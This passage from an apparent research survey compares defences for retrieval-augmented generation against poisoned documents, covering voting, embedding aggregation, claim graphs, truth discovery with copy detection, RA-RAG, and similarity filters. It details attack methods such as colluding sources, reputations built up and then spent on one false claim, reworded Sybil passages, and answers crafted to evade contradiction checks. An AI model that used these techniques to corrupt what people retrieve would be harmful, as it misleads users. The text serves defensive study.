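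Attacks succeeded against these defences 23% of the time with one planted passage, 52% with two and 59% with three. Two planted passages out of five are a minority, so the 52% success rate fits the earlier point that many genuine passages don't contain the answer. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might extract more correct answers from the genuine passages, but not from those that lack the answer.

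### Sampling from longer lists

Brute force becomes impractical with hundreds of documents. For longer lists, ReliabilityRAG draws small random samples, asks the model for an answer from each, and looks for the largest set of samples with consistent answers. In the main tests, it drew 20 samples of two documents each from a list of 50. Each document was 0.9 times as likely to be drawn as the one ranked just above it, so the first result had about a 10% chance of being picked on each draw and the last had less than 0.1%. An operator could replace search rank with weights learned from each source's record.

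The protection depends on the planted documents' total weight, not their number. If that weight is η and each sample contains *s* documents, a sample is free of planted documents with probability

(1 − η)^*s*

With η = 0.1 and *s* = 2, each sample has an 81% chance of being clean. Across 20 samples, the probability that at least half are clean is at least 97.9%. This guarantee is useful only if the clean samples agree and the NLI model can distinguish them from the others. Forty planted pages at the bottom of a long list might have little combined weight, while a single page at the top would have 10% of the weight.

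With sampling, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the news questions was 77% without an attack. With one planted falsehood, it was 64% when the false document ranked first, 75% when it ranked 25th and 76% when it ranked last. Without a defence, the corresponding scores were 45%, 61% and 61%. Sampling gives good protection against attackers who can reach only the lower ranks, but less against those who can reach the top. In a separate test of planted instructions with Mistral-7B, attacks from the top position succeeded more often against sampling than against RobustRAG.

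The additional steps raised the median time per question with Mistral-7B from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds for ten documents and from 0.25 to 1.32 seconds for 50, mostly because the model had to produce the separate answers.

### An attack aimed at the contradiction check

Most of these tests used attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Shen and colleagues also tried one designed to get past the NLI model. The planted document led the language model to answer "A or B", where A was the correct answer and B the false one. In the tax example, the answer would be "$15,000 or $15,500", which an NLI model rarely treats as a contradiction of "$15,000".

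They tested this attack on the sampling version with Mistral-7B. With the planted document in first place, the system selected it on 72.4% of questions, up from 61.4%. But accuracy did not fall; it was 57.8%, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary attack. The model often chose the correct answer when it saw "A or B" alongside documents that supported only A.

This way of avoiding contradiction, and so detection, made the attack much weaker. Even against an undefended system, accuracy was 33.4% with the "A or B" document in last place, compared with 9.2% under the ordinary attack. The test doesn't cover an attacker who exploits existing disagreement among honest pages, as in the second tax example, and doesn't need to get past the NLI model.

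### Aggregating embeddings

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, look for a majority among the documents' embeddings instead of generating a separate answer for every document. In the main tests, the system retrieved eight texts and formed all 56 possible groups of three. It joined each group's three embeddings end to end into one long vector, then measured the angles between these vectors.

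For each group, the system found the smallest angle around it that contained more than half of all the groups. It selected the group with the smallest angle because that group was closest to the majority. It then averaged the group's three embeddings, giving more weight to texts that resembled the question, and passed the average to the language model in place of the texts.

The guarantee requires groups without any planted text to make up more than half of the total:

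C(*K* − ε, *n*) > ½ × C(*K*, *n*)

C(*K*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* texts from *K*, and ε is the number of planted texts. With eight texts in groups of three, one planted text leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, which is enough. Two planted texts leave only 20, which is too few, so the guarantee covers one planted text in eight. A vote among the eight individual texts would tolerate three if the honest texts all gave one answer and the planted texts all gave another. Tan and colleagues report that 20% of the texts in their tests were poisoned, which is between one and two texts out of eight. Any tests with two planted texts fell outside the guarantee.

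The guarantee also applies only to the embedding, where it limits the angle by which an attack can move the final average. For Mistral-7B and PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, the average limit was about 70 degrees (1.23 radians). Patil's altered tax sentence had a similarity of 0.9997 to the original, an angle of about 1.4 degrees. The two measurements used different embeddings, but the gap is so large that the limit cannot rule out a change from $15,000 to $15,500. The proof that the selected group is clean also depends on some separation between clean and poisoned texts in the embedding space, and texts that differ in one figure may have almost none.

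The measured results were much better than the guarantee. Across three question sets, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded against Vicuna-7B on 33–45% of questions without a defence and on 0–1% with PRA-RAG. GPT-5-mini, the newest model tested, gave the attacker's answer on 0–9% of questions with the defence. PRA-RAG also reduced accuracy on clean documents, by 5–14 percentage points for Vicuna-7B and 1–6 for Mistral-7B. It took about 6 seconds per question on Natural Questions, compared with 27 for RobustRAG in the same test.

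*RAGSentinel* (2026) also looks for agreement in the embedding space. It estimates where the legitimate documents lie by using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the documents' vectors. This depends on planted documents being a minority.

### A graph of claims for long answers

A long answer may combine dozens of facts, so one page can be right about some and wrong about others. The *MIRAGE* defence (not the attack of the same name) therefore checks individual sentences.

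The defence treats each sentence in the retrieved passages as a claim. It pairs claims from different passages if they share enough words, and an NLI model judges whether one supports or contradicts the other. It also searches for corrections or disputes about the leading claims. Each claim *c* receives a score:

*s*(*c*) = ln(1 + *n*(*c*)) + 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × relevance

Here *n*(*c*) is the number of claims that support claim *c*, trust is the weight of the claim's web domain, and relevance is the retrieval score of its passage. The system then tries to find the set of claims with the highest total of scores plus support links minus contradiction links, removing claims one at a time for as long as the total improves.

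A gate then lets the model use the surviving claims only if they come from at least two domains and contradictions make up no more than 98% of the links between them. Otherwise, the model answers from what it learned in training.

The researchers tested this with 20 passages per question. GPT-4o-mini had rewritten half or all of them to contain an error, such as a wrong year or an invented committee. The table gives GPT-5-mini's average score, out of 100, for how well web evidence supported the claims in its answers. Without retrieval, the model scored 70.3.

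| Retrieved passages | No defence | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| All genuine | 82.7 | 83.6 |
| Half rewritten | 54.4 | 80.5 |
| All rewritten | 37.7 | 73.7 |

The gate blocked every set of fully rewritten passages, so the model answered from memory rather than by finding the truth among them. It was also told to avoid speculation, an instruction missing from the ordinary no-retrieval test. This may explain why its score was slightly higher than 70.3.

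The gate's perfect record is surprising, since it tolerates contradictions in up to 98% of the links. The requirement for two domains mattered most. Removing it cut GPT-4o-mini's score on fully rewritten passages from 78.0 to 57.3. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the passages under instructions to leave out web addresses, and the defence labels a passage without an address as coming from an unknown domain. If the passages lost their original addresses, they would all have counted as one source. The gate would then have blocked them, whatever they claimed, for lacking the addresses that a real attacker's pages would have.

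MIRAGE assumes that true claims recur across sources while false ones contradict one another, rather than assuming a limit on the number of planted documents. The test suited this assumption because GPT-4o-mini introduced errors into each passage separately, with no common false story. The researchers acknowledge that coordinated misinformation may look trustworthy.

The tax examples show how this could happen. Suppose every link has a weight of 1, all ten claims have the same trust and relevance, and the system always removes the claim whose removal improves the total most. If six honest claims say $15,000 and four planted ones disagree, it removes the planted claims. If the honest claims are split evenly between two figures, it removes all six and keeps the planted ones. The search for corrections might still find a page that refutes the planted figure of $15,500. If it doesn't, nothing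 contradicts the four remaining claims, and they pass the gate as long as the attacker has spread them over two domains.

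## Estimating a source's reliability from its agreement with others

A plain majority vote gives a careless website as much influence as a careful one. An operator can assign weights in advance by type of publisher, but these cannot separate an accurate blog from an inaccurate one. Truth discovery methods estimate the weights from the claims themselves. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe truth discovery as deciding which data are true while estimating how reliable each source is. The two estimates depend on each other, because a claim is probably true if reliable sources make it, and a source is probably reliable if its claims are true. The program starts from a guess, such as equal reliability for every source, and picks the best-supported claims. It then uses those claims to re-estimate each source's reliability, and repeats both steps until the results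 settle. Jiang and colleagues had a language model score each statement from its own knowledge, whereas truth discovery relies on which sources agree with each other.

TruthFinder, an early system, calculated the probability that a claim is true as the probability that at least one of the sources making it is right. It ignored the sources that disagreed. By that rule, ten websites that are each right half the time would give a claim a probability of 99.9%, even if nine of them had copied it from the tenth. TruthFinder reduced such scores with a general discount, whether or not any source had copied.

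### How shared errors reveal copying

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, replaced the general discount with an estimate of which sources copy from which. In their example, five databases list the employers of five researchers. One database is right about all five researchers, another about three, and a third about two. The last two databases copied from the third and introduced an error. A majority vote gives the wrong employer for three of the five researchers, because the third database and its two copies outnumber the two better databases.

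The method relies on the fact that a question usually has one true answer but many false ones. Two careful sources will often agree because both are right, but they will rarely make the same mistake by chance. Let ε be the probability that a source gets an answer wrong, *n* the number of possible false answers, all equally likely, and *c* the probability that a copier copies any given answer. Then

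*P*(same true answer | independent) = (1 − ε)²

*P*(same false answer | independent) = ε²/*n*

*P*(same true answer | copying) = (1 − ε)*c* + (1 − ε)²(1 − *c*)

*P*(same false answer | copying) = ε*c* + (ε²/*n*)(1 − *c*)

The table uses settings from one of their experiments, with ε = 0.2, *n* = 100 and *c* = 0.8.

| The two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Ratio |
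|---|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same false answer | 0.0004 | 0.160 | 400 |
| Different answers | 0.360 | 0.072 | 0.2 |

One shared error multiplies the odds of copying by 400, about as much as 33 shared truths. If the program starts with a 20% probability that two sources are connected, one shared truth raises it to 23% and one shared error to 99%. The comparison uses the answers, not the wording, so an attacker can't avoid it by rephrasing the copies. It doesn't show who copied from whom, but according to *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), a source is more likely to be a partial copier if its accuracy on the shared answers differs markedly from its accuracy on the rest.

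A shared error is weaker evidence of copying when many honest sources make the same one. Dong and colleagues mention outdated values as an example, and the tax deduction fits, since pages that still give $15,000 may just be old. If one outdated figure accounts for half of all errors, a shared error multiplies the odds of copying by only about 16. A program that assumed 100 equally likely errors would wrongly treat many of the outdated pages as copies.

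Once the program has estimated the probability of copying, it counts the first source for a claim in full and multiplies each later source's vote by 1 − *c* × *P*(copying) for every source already counted. If three sources agree and each pair has a 40% chance of being connected, they get 1 + 0.68 + 0.46 = 2.14 votes instead of three. In the example of the five databases, this corrects two of the three mistakes. Weighting the sources by accuracy as well corrects the last one, and the estimated accuracies end up at 0.97, 0.61, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21, close to the true values of 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

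Dong and colleagues also tested the method on listings from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about a book's authors. They checked the results for 100 books against the covers. Majority voting got 71% right, weighting by accuracy 79%, copy detection 83%, and accuracy weighting combined with copy detection 87%. But in simulations where 80% of the sources were copiers, weighting by accuracy without copy detection did worse than majority voting, because copiers agree with one another and so look accurate and gain weight.

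### RA-RAG

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, brought truth discovery to RAG with a system called RA-RAG. It has no copy detection. Before the system goes into service, the operator groups the documents by source, which could mean a news site or a single social media account, and prepares a set of fact-checking questions, such as "What causes COVID-19?". The language model answers each question separately from each source's documents. With *N* sources, the algorithm then works as follows:

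1. Give every source *i* the same weight, *v*ᵢ = 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights of the sources behind each answer and choose the answer with the highest total.
3. Estimate each source's reliability as *w*ᵢ = (answers that match the chosen ones) / (questions the source answered).
4. Rescale the reliability into a new weight, *v*ᵢ = *N* × *w*ᵢ − 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the weights stop changing or the program reaches a set number of rounds.

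Estimating reliability from agreement doesn't require known correct answers. A natural language inference (NLI) model groups answers that mean the same thing, and "I don't know" doesn't count against a source.

The rescaling comes from *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014), which studies how to combine labels from paid online workers. With *L* possible labels, a worker who guesses at random is right 1/*L* of the time, so the weight *L* × *w* − 1 gives that worker no influence. Li and Yu derived the weight by minimising a bound on the error rate, assuming that workers make mistakes independently. Hwang and colleagues replaced *L* with *N*, because *N* sources can give at most *N* different answers.

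In one of their examples, six sources were asked when a television series returned. Two gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three had nothing relevant. The two that agreed had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, so their weights came to 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48. The source that gave November 2017 had a reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so its answer, which was correct, outweighed theirs.

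The estimates are only useful if the answers come from the sources. When Llama 3 8B received irrelevant documents on one question set, it still gave the correct answer 26% of the time, apparently from memory, and an invented one 23% of the time. A source with no relevant documents could therefore seem reliable because of the model's own knowledge. RA-RAG uses another model to check whether the documents support each answer, and replaces unsupported answers with "I don't know". This cut correct answers to 4% and invented ones to 5%.

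When a user asks a question, RA-RAG goes through the sources from the most to the least reliable, stops once it has found four with relevant information, and takes a weighted vote among them. With 1,000 sources, this reduced model calls from 1,000 to about nine per question, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Estimating the reliabilities of 1,000 sources took nearly 15 hours on one graphics processor, so an operator would not want to repeat it often.

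### Tests on simulated and real sources

Hwang and colleagues simulated nine sources. Honest sources were correct 90% of the time and adversarial ones 10%, and each source covered about 60% of the questions. RA-RAG estimated each source's reliability from 200 questions, then answered 1,400 others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B. The last column gives the results of a vote weighted by the sources' true reliabilities.

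| Adversaries among nine sources | Majority vote | RobustRAG | RA-RAG | True reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0 | 67.6 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| 3 | 68.6 | 54.0 | 71.7 | 71.9 |
| 5 | 55.7 | 36.8 | 67.2 | 67.0 |
| 7 | 32.7 | 20.1 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

Even with seven adversaries, RA-RAG did as well as a system that knew the true reliabilities. This success without an honest majority depended on how the adversaries chose their falsehoods. For each question, Hwang and colleagues prepared nine wrong answers, and each source that was due to give misinformation picked one at random, without coordinating with the others.

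Two honest sources that both answer a question can be expected to agree 81% of the time, while two adversaries, or an adversary and an honest source, can be expected to agree only 10% of the time. The two honest sources stand out even among seven adversaries because they are the only pair that regularly agrees. If the adversaries had all used the same wrong answer for each question, any two of them would have agreed 82% of the time, and only the size of their group would have distinguished their pattern of agreement from that of honest sources. The results show that RA-RAG works well against many unreliable sources acting separately, but they give no evidence about how it handles collusion.

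For a test on real sources, Hwang and colleagues collected claims by two politicians that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated, and posts from an X account that shares breaking news. They turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, retrieved 20 results from Google News and had GPT-4o-mini answer.

| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | True reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 |
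| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 |
| User A | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 |

The estimates put the three sources in the right order and were off by at most eight points. But the test measured how well each source agreed with the news, and most of the news outlets were presumably honest. Some of the results may have reported PolitiFact's verdicts. The system correctly judged only 80% of the X account's claims, compared with 93–95% of the politicians' claims, because few other sources had covered such recent events. An attacker's claims about an obscure or very recent subject would be harder to judge for the same reason.

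### When colluding sources win the first vote

Suppose an operator has seven sources that each answer the same 20 fact-checking questions. The honest sources are always right, and the colluding ones all give the same false answer to each question.

| | Four collude, three are honest | Three collude, four are honest |
|---|---|---|
| First vote on every question | False answer wins, 4 to 3 | True answer wins, 4 to 3 |
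| Reliability of each colluding source | 1 | 0 |
| Reliability of each honest source | 0 | 1 |
| New weight of each colluding source | 6 | −1 |
| New weight of each honest source | −1 | 6 |
| Second vote on every question | False answer wins, 24 to −3 | True answer wins, 24 to −3 |

In both cases, the second vote gives the same answers as the first, so the weights stop changing and the program finishes. Iteration has turned a majority of one source into a much larger weighted majority without adding any evidence. If four sources collude, they also fill all four places when a user later asks a question they cover, so RA-RAG never consults the honest sources. Li and Yu acknowledge that their algorithm can get stuck in such a wrong solution. For questions with two possible answers, their guarantee for a single round of reweighting requires seven sources to have an average accuracy of at least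 85%. The average is only 57% in the example with three colluding sources, so the guarantee does not cover that example, although its result is right.

Even a minority of colluding sources can win if the honest sources leave gaps. Suppose, in the earlier case with three colluding sources, that two of the four honest sources have nothing relevant on 14 of the 20 questions, with the gaps spread evenly among them. The colluding sources win those 14 questions by three votes to two and lose the other six by three to four. Their reliability is 14/20 = 0.70, which gives each a weight of 3.9. Each honest source answered 13 questions and matched the chosen answer on six, so its reliability is 0.46 and its weight 2.23. In the second vote, the false answer wins the other six questions by 11.7 to 8.9. The colluding sources now win all 20, and the honest sources' reliability drops to zero in the next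 round. Honest sources therefore need to cover most of the fact-checking questions as well as outnumber the colluding ones.

Copy detection nearly removes the false answer's lead in the seven-source example, but the false answer still wins. Dong and colleagues warn that a program must look for copying from the first round, because otherwise a source with many copies wins the vote and its errors look like shared truths. At the start of the example, however, both groups agree perfectly among themselves, so both look like copiers. With *c* = 0.8 and copying treated as certain, the four colluding sources have 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 = 1.248 votes and the three honest ones have 1.24. Perfect agreement counts against the honest sources under this method. Real honest sources make separate mistakes, which would make them look more independent and could change the result.

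Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, explain why no calculation on ratings alone can identify the honest raters when fewer than half are honest. Among students grading one another's work, for example, an adversary can create a group whose ratings have exactly the same pattern as the honest ones but apply to the wrong items.

Steinhardt and colleagues solve this by having the operator rate a few items. Honest raters roughly agree, so they form a large group, and there can be only a few groups that large. The operator picks the one that best matches their own ratings. The number of items the operator must rate depends on the accuracy required, not on how many raters or items there are. In the seven-source example, checking one question against a trust anchor, such as the IRS's current page on the deduction, would be enough to identify the honest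 group. Real sources make mistakes, so they would need more checks. The operator rates items only after everyone else has answered, so that adversaries can't tailor their answers to the operator's. An operator of RA-RAG could similarly choose the verified questions at random and keep them secret.

Other methods use additional information or relations between sources. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) allows adversaries to coordinate their answers, and the number of adversaries it can tolerate depends on the additional information available. *SmartMTD* (Fang and Wang, 2017) builds graphs of the relations between sources to detect malicious agreement when a question may have several true answers. *SLiMFast* (2015) adds a signal for each pair of sources that agree on a wrong answer. In a test on online news sites, this improved accuracy when the program had very few verified answers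 to learn from.

*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) examines attacks on CRH and GTM, two widely used truth discovery methods that estimate numerical values. In a simulation in *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) with 40 ordinary workers and five experts, weighted voting became less accurate than plain voting once adversaries made up about 30% of the workers, well short of a majority. Two probabilistic methods held up until about 35%, though their results became more erratic as adversaries increased.

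### A good reputation spent on one false claim

A source can also mislead the system without winning any false votes during estimation. It answers the fact-checking questions accurately, earns a high weight and later uses that weight to support a false claim. Reliability is an average over past answers, so it is little warning of such a change. Even if one of 200 fact-checking questions covered the false claim, the source's reliability would fall only from 100% to 99.5%.

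Suppose two of seven sources have a perfect record and give the false deduction of $15,500, while the other five have a reliability of 0.6 and give the correct figure. The weights are 6 for each of the two and 3.2 for each of the five. In a vote among all seven, the correct figure wins 16 to 12. But RA-RAG consults only four sources, starting with the most reliable, so it takes the two false answers and two of the correct ones, and the false figure wins 12 to 6.4. Hwang and colleagues found that four sources were enough to keep accuracy stable, but their adversaries were unreliable throughout and so ranked last.

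Dong and colleagues measured how well copy detection resists this kind of deception. They simulated groups of falsifiers trying to change true answers in a collection of 25 other sources, only five of them independent. When the falsifiers copied everything from one another, even 1,000 of them could not change any answer. But when their leader was accurate on everything except the targeted answer and the others copied most, but not all, of its answers, four falsifiers were enough to change one answer. Such a group shares many truths and only one falsehood, so it looks like a set of good sources that happen to agree. The same kind of group needed more than 700 members to change five answers, because every further shared falsehood is strong evidence of copying.

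That result suggests that copy detection limits how often a group can exploit its reputation but doesn't prevent the first use. Copy detection is also vulnerable to falsifiers who are less accurate but copy only half of their answers. These falsifiers looked more independent, and 100 or fewer were enough to change 50 answers.

A reliable source can start spreading false claims without its owner planning it. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a hacked account that suddenly spreads a lot of misinformation, and suggest updating the reliability estimates continuously. This would catch a flood of false claims much sooner than an occasional recalculation, but it would not catch one isolated false claim. An operator could also limit how much weight a source gains from a good record. In the example with two perfect records, equal weights would still produce a two-to-two tie if the system consulted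 only four sources, but the correct figure would win five to two if it consulted all seven.

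## Forged corroboration

Dong and colleagues use a long record of answers to detect copying, but a retrieval system often has only a handful of passages about one question. To fake a consensus among them, an attacker must plant passages that agree closely enough to reinforce one another but differ enough not to look like copies of a single text. Each must also resemble the question, or the retriever won't select it.

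Li and colleagues tested RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG against passages planted to support the same falsehood. They point out that such passages end up close to the question and to each other, so a filter that looks for outliers will miss them. In their tests, the attacker had three differently worded passages for each question. At least one reached the top five in 94.1% of cases, and all three did in 52.9%, which gave the attacker a majority of the passages given to the model. The researchers added the passages directly to a shortlist of 50 candidates, so these figures don't account for the difficulty of reaching the shortlist.

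Language models make such variations easy to write. The attack in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) uses five short passages in a neutral reference style, each with a different rhetorical role. *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes an attack that splits the false claim between documents. In one example, a document states that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic Games, and another states that the winner of those games also won the 2018 World Cup. A model that combines the two concludes that Argentina won the 2018 World Cup. Neither document makes that claim, so a filter that compares passages finds no repeated claim to flag. The attack can fail when genuine documents dominate the results and answer the question more directly.

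### Filters that look for copies

The simplest filter measures how many words two passages share:

overlap = (words in both passages) / (words in either passage)

The filter removes identical copies, which have an overlap of 1, but misses paraphrases. For example, "The 2025 standard deduction is $15,500" and "Single filers can subtract $15,500 in 2025" make the same false claim, but they share only two of their 11 distinct words, so their overlap is 0.18.

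Texts on the same subject have similar embedding vectors however they are worded. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this in the filtering defence that Dahal and Xiong later tested. The system first sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings. Passages that an attacker generates with the same model for the same question and false answer tend to fall into one tight group. The system then uses ROUGE-L to measure the word sequences that members of a group share. It deletes the group if they share a lot of wording and otherwise keeps it, to avoid throwing out honest passages along with a single planted one.

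In the second stage, the language model writes down information about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining passages and discards those that conflict. This stage provided most of the protection against a single planted document, which belongs to no group. With Mistral Nemo 12B on MS MARCO, a set of search queries, a PoisonedRAG-style attack succeeded on 43% of questions without a defence, 44% with the first stage and 12% with both. Because the second stage relies on the model's training, it offers little help with a tax figure announced after that training.

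Later results for TrustRAG vary widely. Dahal and Xiong found that it greatly reduced the number of false answers endorsed. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that it wrongly flagged many genuine texts on three question sets. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack success rate of 26.0% with TrustRAG and 27.5% without a defence. TrustRAG blocked 27% of questions when no text had been planted, but only 12% of the poisoned ones. The paper describes TrustRAG as a consensus-scoring method, so the version tested may have differed from the original.

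### RAGDefender and its adaptive tests

Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, built RAGDefender, a filter that needs no additional calls to a language model. For questions that a single passage can answer, it works as follows:

1. Sort the retrieved passages into two groups by similarity.
2. Find the five most important terms across the passages, and count how many passages contain more than half of them.
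3. If most passages do, assume that the larger group is planted. Otherwise, assume that the smaller one is. The size of that group, *N*, is the estimated number of planted passages.
4. Find the *N*(*N* − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages, and delete the *N* passages that feature most strongly in those pairs.

On the MS MARCO questions, planted passages had an average similarity of 0.976 to each other, compared with 0.309 for genuine ones. The RAGDefender filter exploits this gap. With GPT-4o and four planted passages for every genuine one, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 3% of Natural Questions with RAGDefender and 84% with RobustRAG. The filter's results depended on the system around it. In BlendedRAG, a different retrieval design, with six planted passages for every genuine one, it reduced the average success rate only from 90% to 62%.

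Kim and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the filter. These tests used MS MARCO, with two planted passages for every genuine one.

| Attacker's adaptation | Attack success rate with RAGDefender (%) |
|---|---|
| Made the planted passages less similar to one another | 15 |
| Replaced words with synonyms | 12 |
| Paraphrased with different sentence structures | 8 |
| Combined these methods | 13 |

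Without a defence, the attack that reduced similarity succeeded 97% of the time. Kim and colleagues suggest that synonyms failed because the passages had to keep certain key terms to stay relevant to the question. On Natural Questions, they also tested an attacker who planted several groups of passages, each supporting a different false answer. With ten planted passages for every genuine one, this attack succeeded 18% of the time with the defence and 99% without it.

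These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than many real questions, for which several genuine passages agree. Here, each question came with one passage that contained the answer and several that were only loosely related. The planted passages were therefore the only large group on the subject, even when they were reworded.

Suppose that, in the tax example, six honest articles give the original $15,000 deduction and four reworded planted ones give $15,500. Nearly all ten contain terms such as "standard", "deduction" and "single", so RAGDefender treats the larger group as planted and sets *N* to six. It then finds the 15 most similar pairs. If the honest articles resemble one another more than the planted ones do, all 15 pairs come from the honest articles. RAGDefender deletes those six articles, and the model receives only the false figure.

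Kim and colleagues acknowledge that planted passages may not form tight groups, and that the filter can be less consistent with more than ten retrieved passages.

### The cost of treating agreement as suspicious

Li and colleagues measured this problem with a filter of their own, CoordGuard. It gives each pair of retrieved passages a link strength:

link(*i*, *j*) = sim(*i*, *j*) × the smaller of sim(*q*, *i*) and sim(*q*, *j*)

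Two passages have a strong link when they resemble each other and both resemble the question *q*. The filter groups passages whose links are unusually strong for that question, then deletes the group with the highest combined score for similarity, relevance and size.

In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, CoordGuard cut the attack success rate from 57.6% to 16.7%. Deleting the same number of passages at random left it at 48%, so the filter was often finding the right group. But it also deleted passages for about 90% of questions when there was no attack, and accuracy on those questions fell from 32.8% to 19.2%.

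A more cautious version deleted a group only if its score was high compared with scores from ordinary searches. With a different encoder, it kept accuracy at 31.5%, but the attack success rate rose to 33.1%. The scores of poisoned and clean results overlap because honest passages about the same fact also resemble the question and each other. A poisoned set of results scored higher than a clean set 66–74% of the time, depending on the encoder, compared with 50% for guessing. An operator using such a filter has to choose between letting attacks through and deleting honest passages that agree.

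### The polymorphic Sybil benchmark

Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, directly tested how much varied wording helps an attacker. "Polymorphic" means the planted passages take different forms. For each question, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a group of six passages, all meant to support the same false answer. Qwen2.5-72B then rejected groups in which too many passages supported only the true answer. The final benchmark has 2,982 groups, with an average word overlap of 0.32 between two passages in the same group.

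For 500 of the questions, they also made groups of six nearly identical passages and compared how well filters caught each kind. All figures are percentages.

| Filter | Near-identical groups caught | Varied groups caught | Honest pairs on the same topic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap of 0.60 or more | 100 | 0 | Not reported |
| Embedding similarity of 0.90 or more | 100 | 98.6 | 12.1 |
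| Embedding similarity of 0.95 or more | 100 | 85.8 | 1.8 |
| Embedding similarity of 0.99 or more | 100 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The design almost guaranteed the result in the first row. The near-identical groups had an overlap of about 1, and an early stage of the work had already discarded varied groups with an overlap above 0.60. The embedding results are more informative. At a threshold of 0.95, the filter still caught most varied groups despite the rewording.

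The false-positive rate of 1.8% applies to pairs of passages, and ten passages form 45 pairs. If all ten were honest and on the same topic, and each pair had an independent 1.8% chance of a flag, 56% of such lists would contain at least one flagged pair. This is only a rough guide because real pairs are not independent. The harm from a false flag also depends on what the operator does with it. Merging two similar passages into one vote loses much less information than deleting both.

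Another filter flagged text that GPT-2, a small language model, could easily predict. It caught 99.0% of the varied groups, but Lee and Kim give no false-positive rate for it. Clear, ordinary prose is also easy to predict, so the filter might flag most honest passages too.

### Four outcomes instead of two

Varied wording also changed how the language model answered. For each of the 500 questions, Lee and Kim gave Qwen2.5-72B ten passages: the six planted ones, two that supported the correct answer and two others. They sorted the model's answers into four categories.

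| Outcome | What the model gave | Near-identical passages (%) | Varied passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The true answer | 16.4 | 19.2 |
| Hijacked | The attacker's answer | 4.0 | 22.8 |
| Abstained | No answer | 38.2 | 30.8 |
| Other error | A different wrong answer | 41.4 | 27.2 |

The model adopted the attacker's answer nearly six times as often when the passages varied in wording as when they were near-identical, but it gave slightly fewer correct answers with the near-identical passages. The attack success rate counts only answers that match the attacker's, so it would make the near-identical attack look almost harmless even though five in six users would not have received the right answer.

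This result is hard to reconcile with Schuster and colleagues' finding that merely repeating a claim shifted models strongly towards it. Their models had to choose between two answers, while Qwen2.5-72B could give any answer or none, which may explain part of the difference. A flaw in the passages may also contribute. At an earlier stage, Lee and Kim had to change the recorded false answer in about a third of the groups to match the one that most of the passages supported. If a near-identical group repeated a passage that supported some other answer, the model's response would count as "other error", and the 4.0% would be too low. Lee and Kim compared the two kinds of group on only one model.

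They tested the varied passages on all 2,982 questions with five models, again with six planted passages out of ten. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Hijacked | Abstained | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.7 | 18.9 | 21.2 | 36.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.4 | 14.6 | 17.4 | 48.7 | 19.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.9 | 18.4 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 41.0 |
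| GPT-4o-mini | 41.9 | 13.9 | 22.2 | 42.8 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.6 | 12.3 | 16.1 | 48.3 | 23.3 |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B had almost the same attack success rate, but Qwen2.5-72B abstained nearly twice as often, while GPT-OSS-120B more often gave some other wrong answer. A user can see an abstention and look elsewhere, but has no warning that an answer is wrong. Part of GPT-OSS-120B's error rate came from counting cut-off responses as errors, since the model reached its output limit on 14–23% of questions.

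When the six passages had to compete for places in the top ten, about four got in on average. Between 15% and 22% of answers were then hijacked, depending on the model and retriever. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may not hold for models in use in December 2026.

### Tampering without a shared falsehood

An attacker who only wants to make answers wrong doesn't need the planted documents to agree. In *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack on their own defence, SecureCollaRAG. The defence collects documents from several sources and links similar ones in a graph. A neural network scores each document's credibility from its content and links, and the system discards documents with low scores. Each source also has a reliability value, which moves after every question towards the average score of its documents.

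In the varied-tampering attack, a language model takes genuine documents, identifies their field and alters them with tactics chosen at random. The altered documents keep most of the original text and do not all support a single answer. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3 on Natural Questions when fewer than half of the sources are malicious. FilterRAG is a rival defence that removes documents with unusually many keywords.

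| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Varied tampering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9 | 65.0 |
| RobustRAG | 44.5 | 51.5 |
| FilterRAG | 18.0 | 42.4 |
| SecureCollaRAG | 16.1 | 27.1 |

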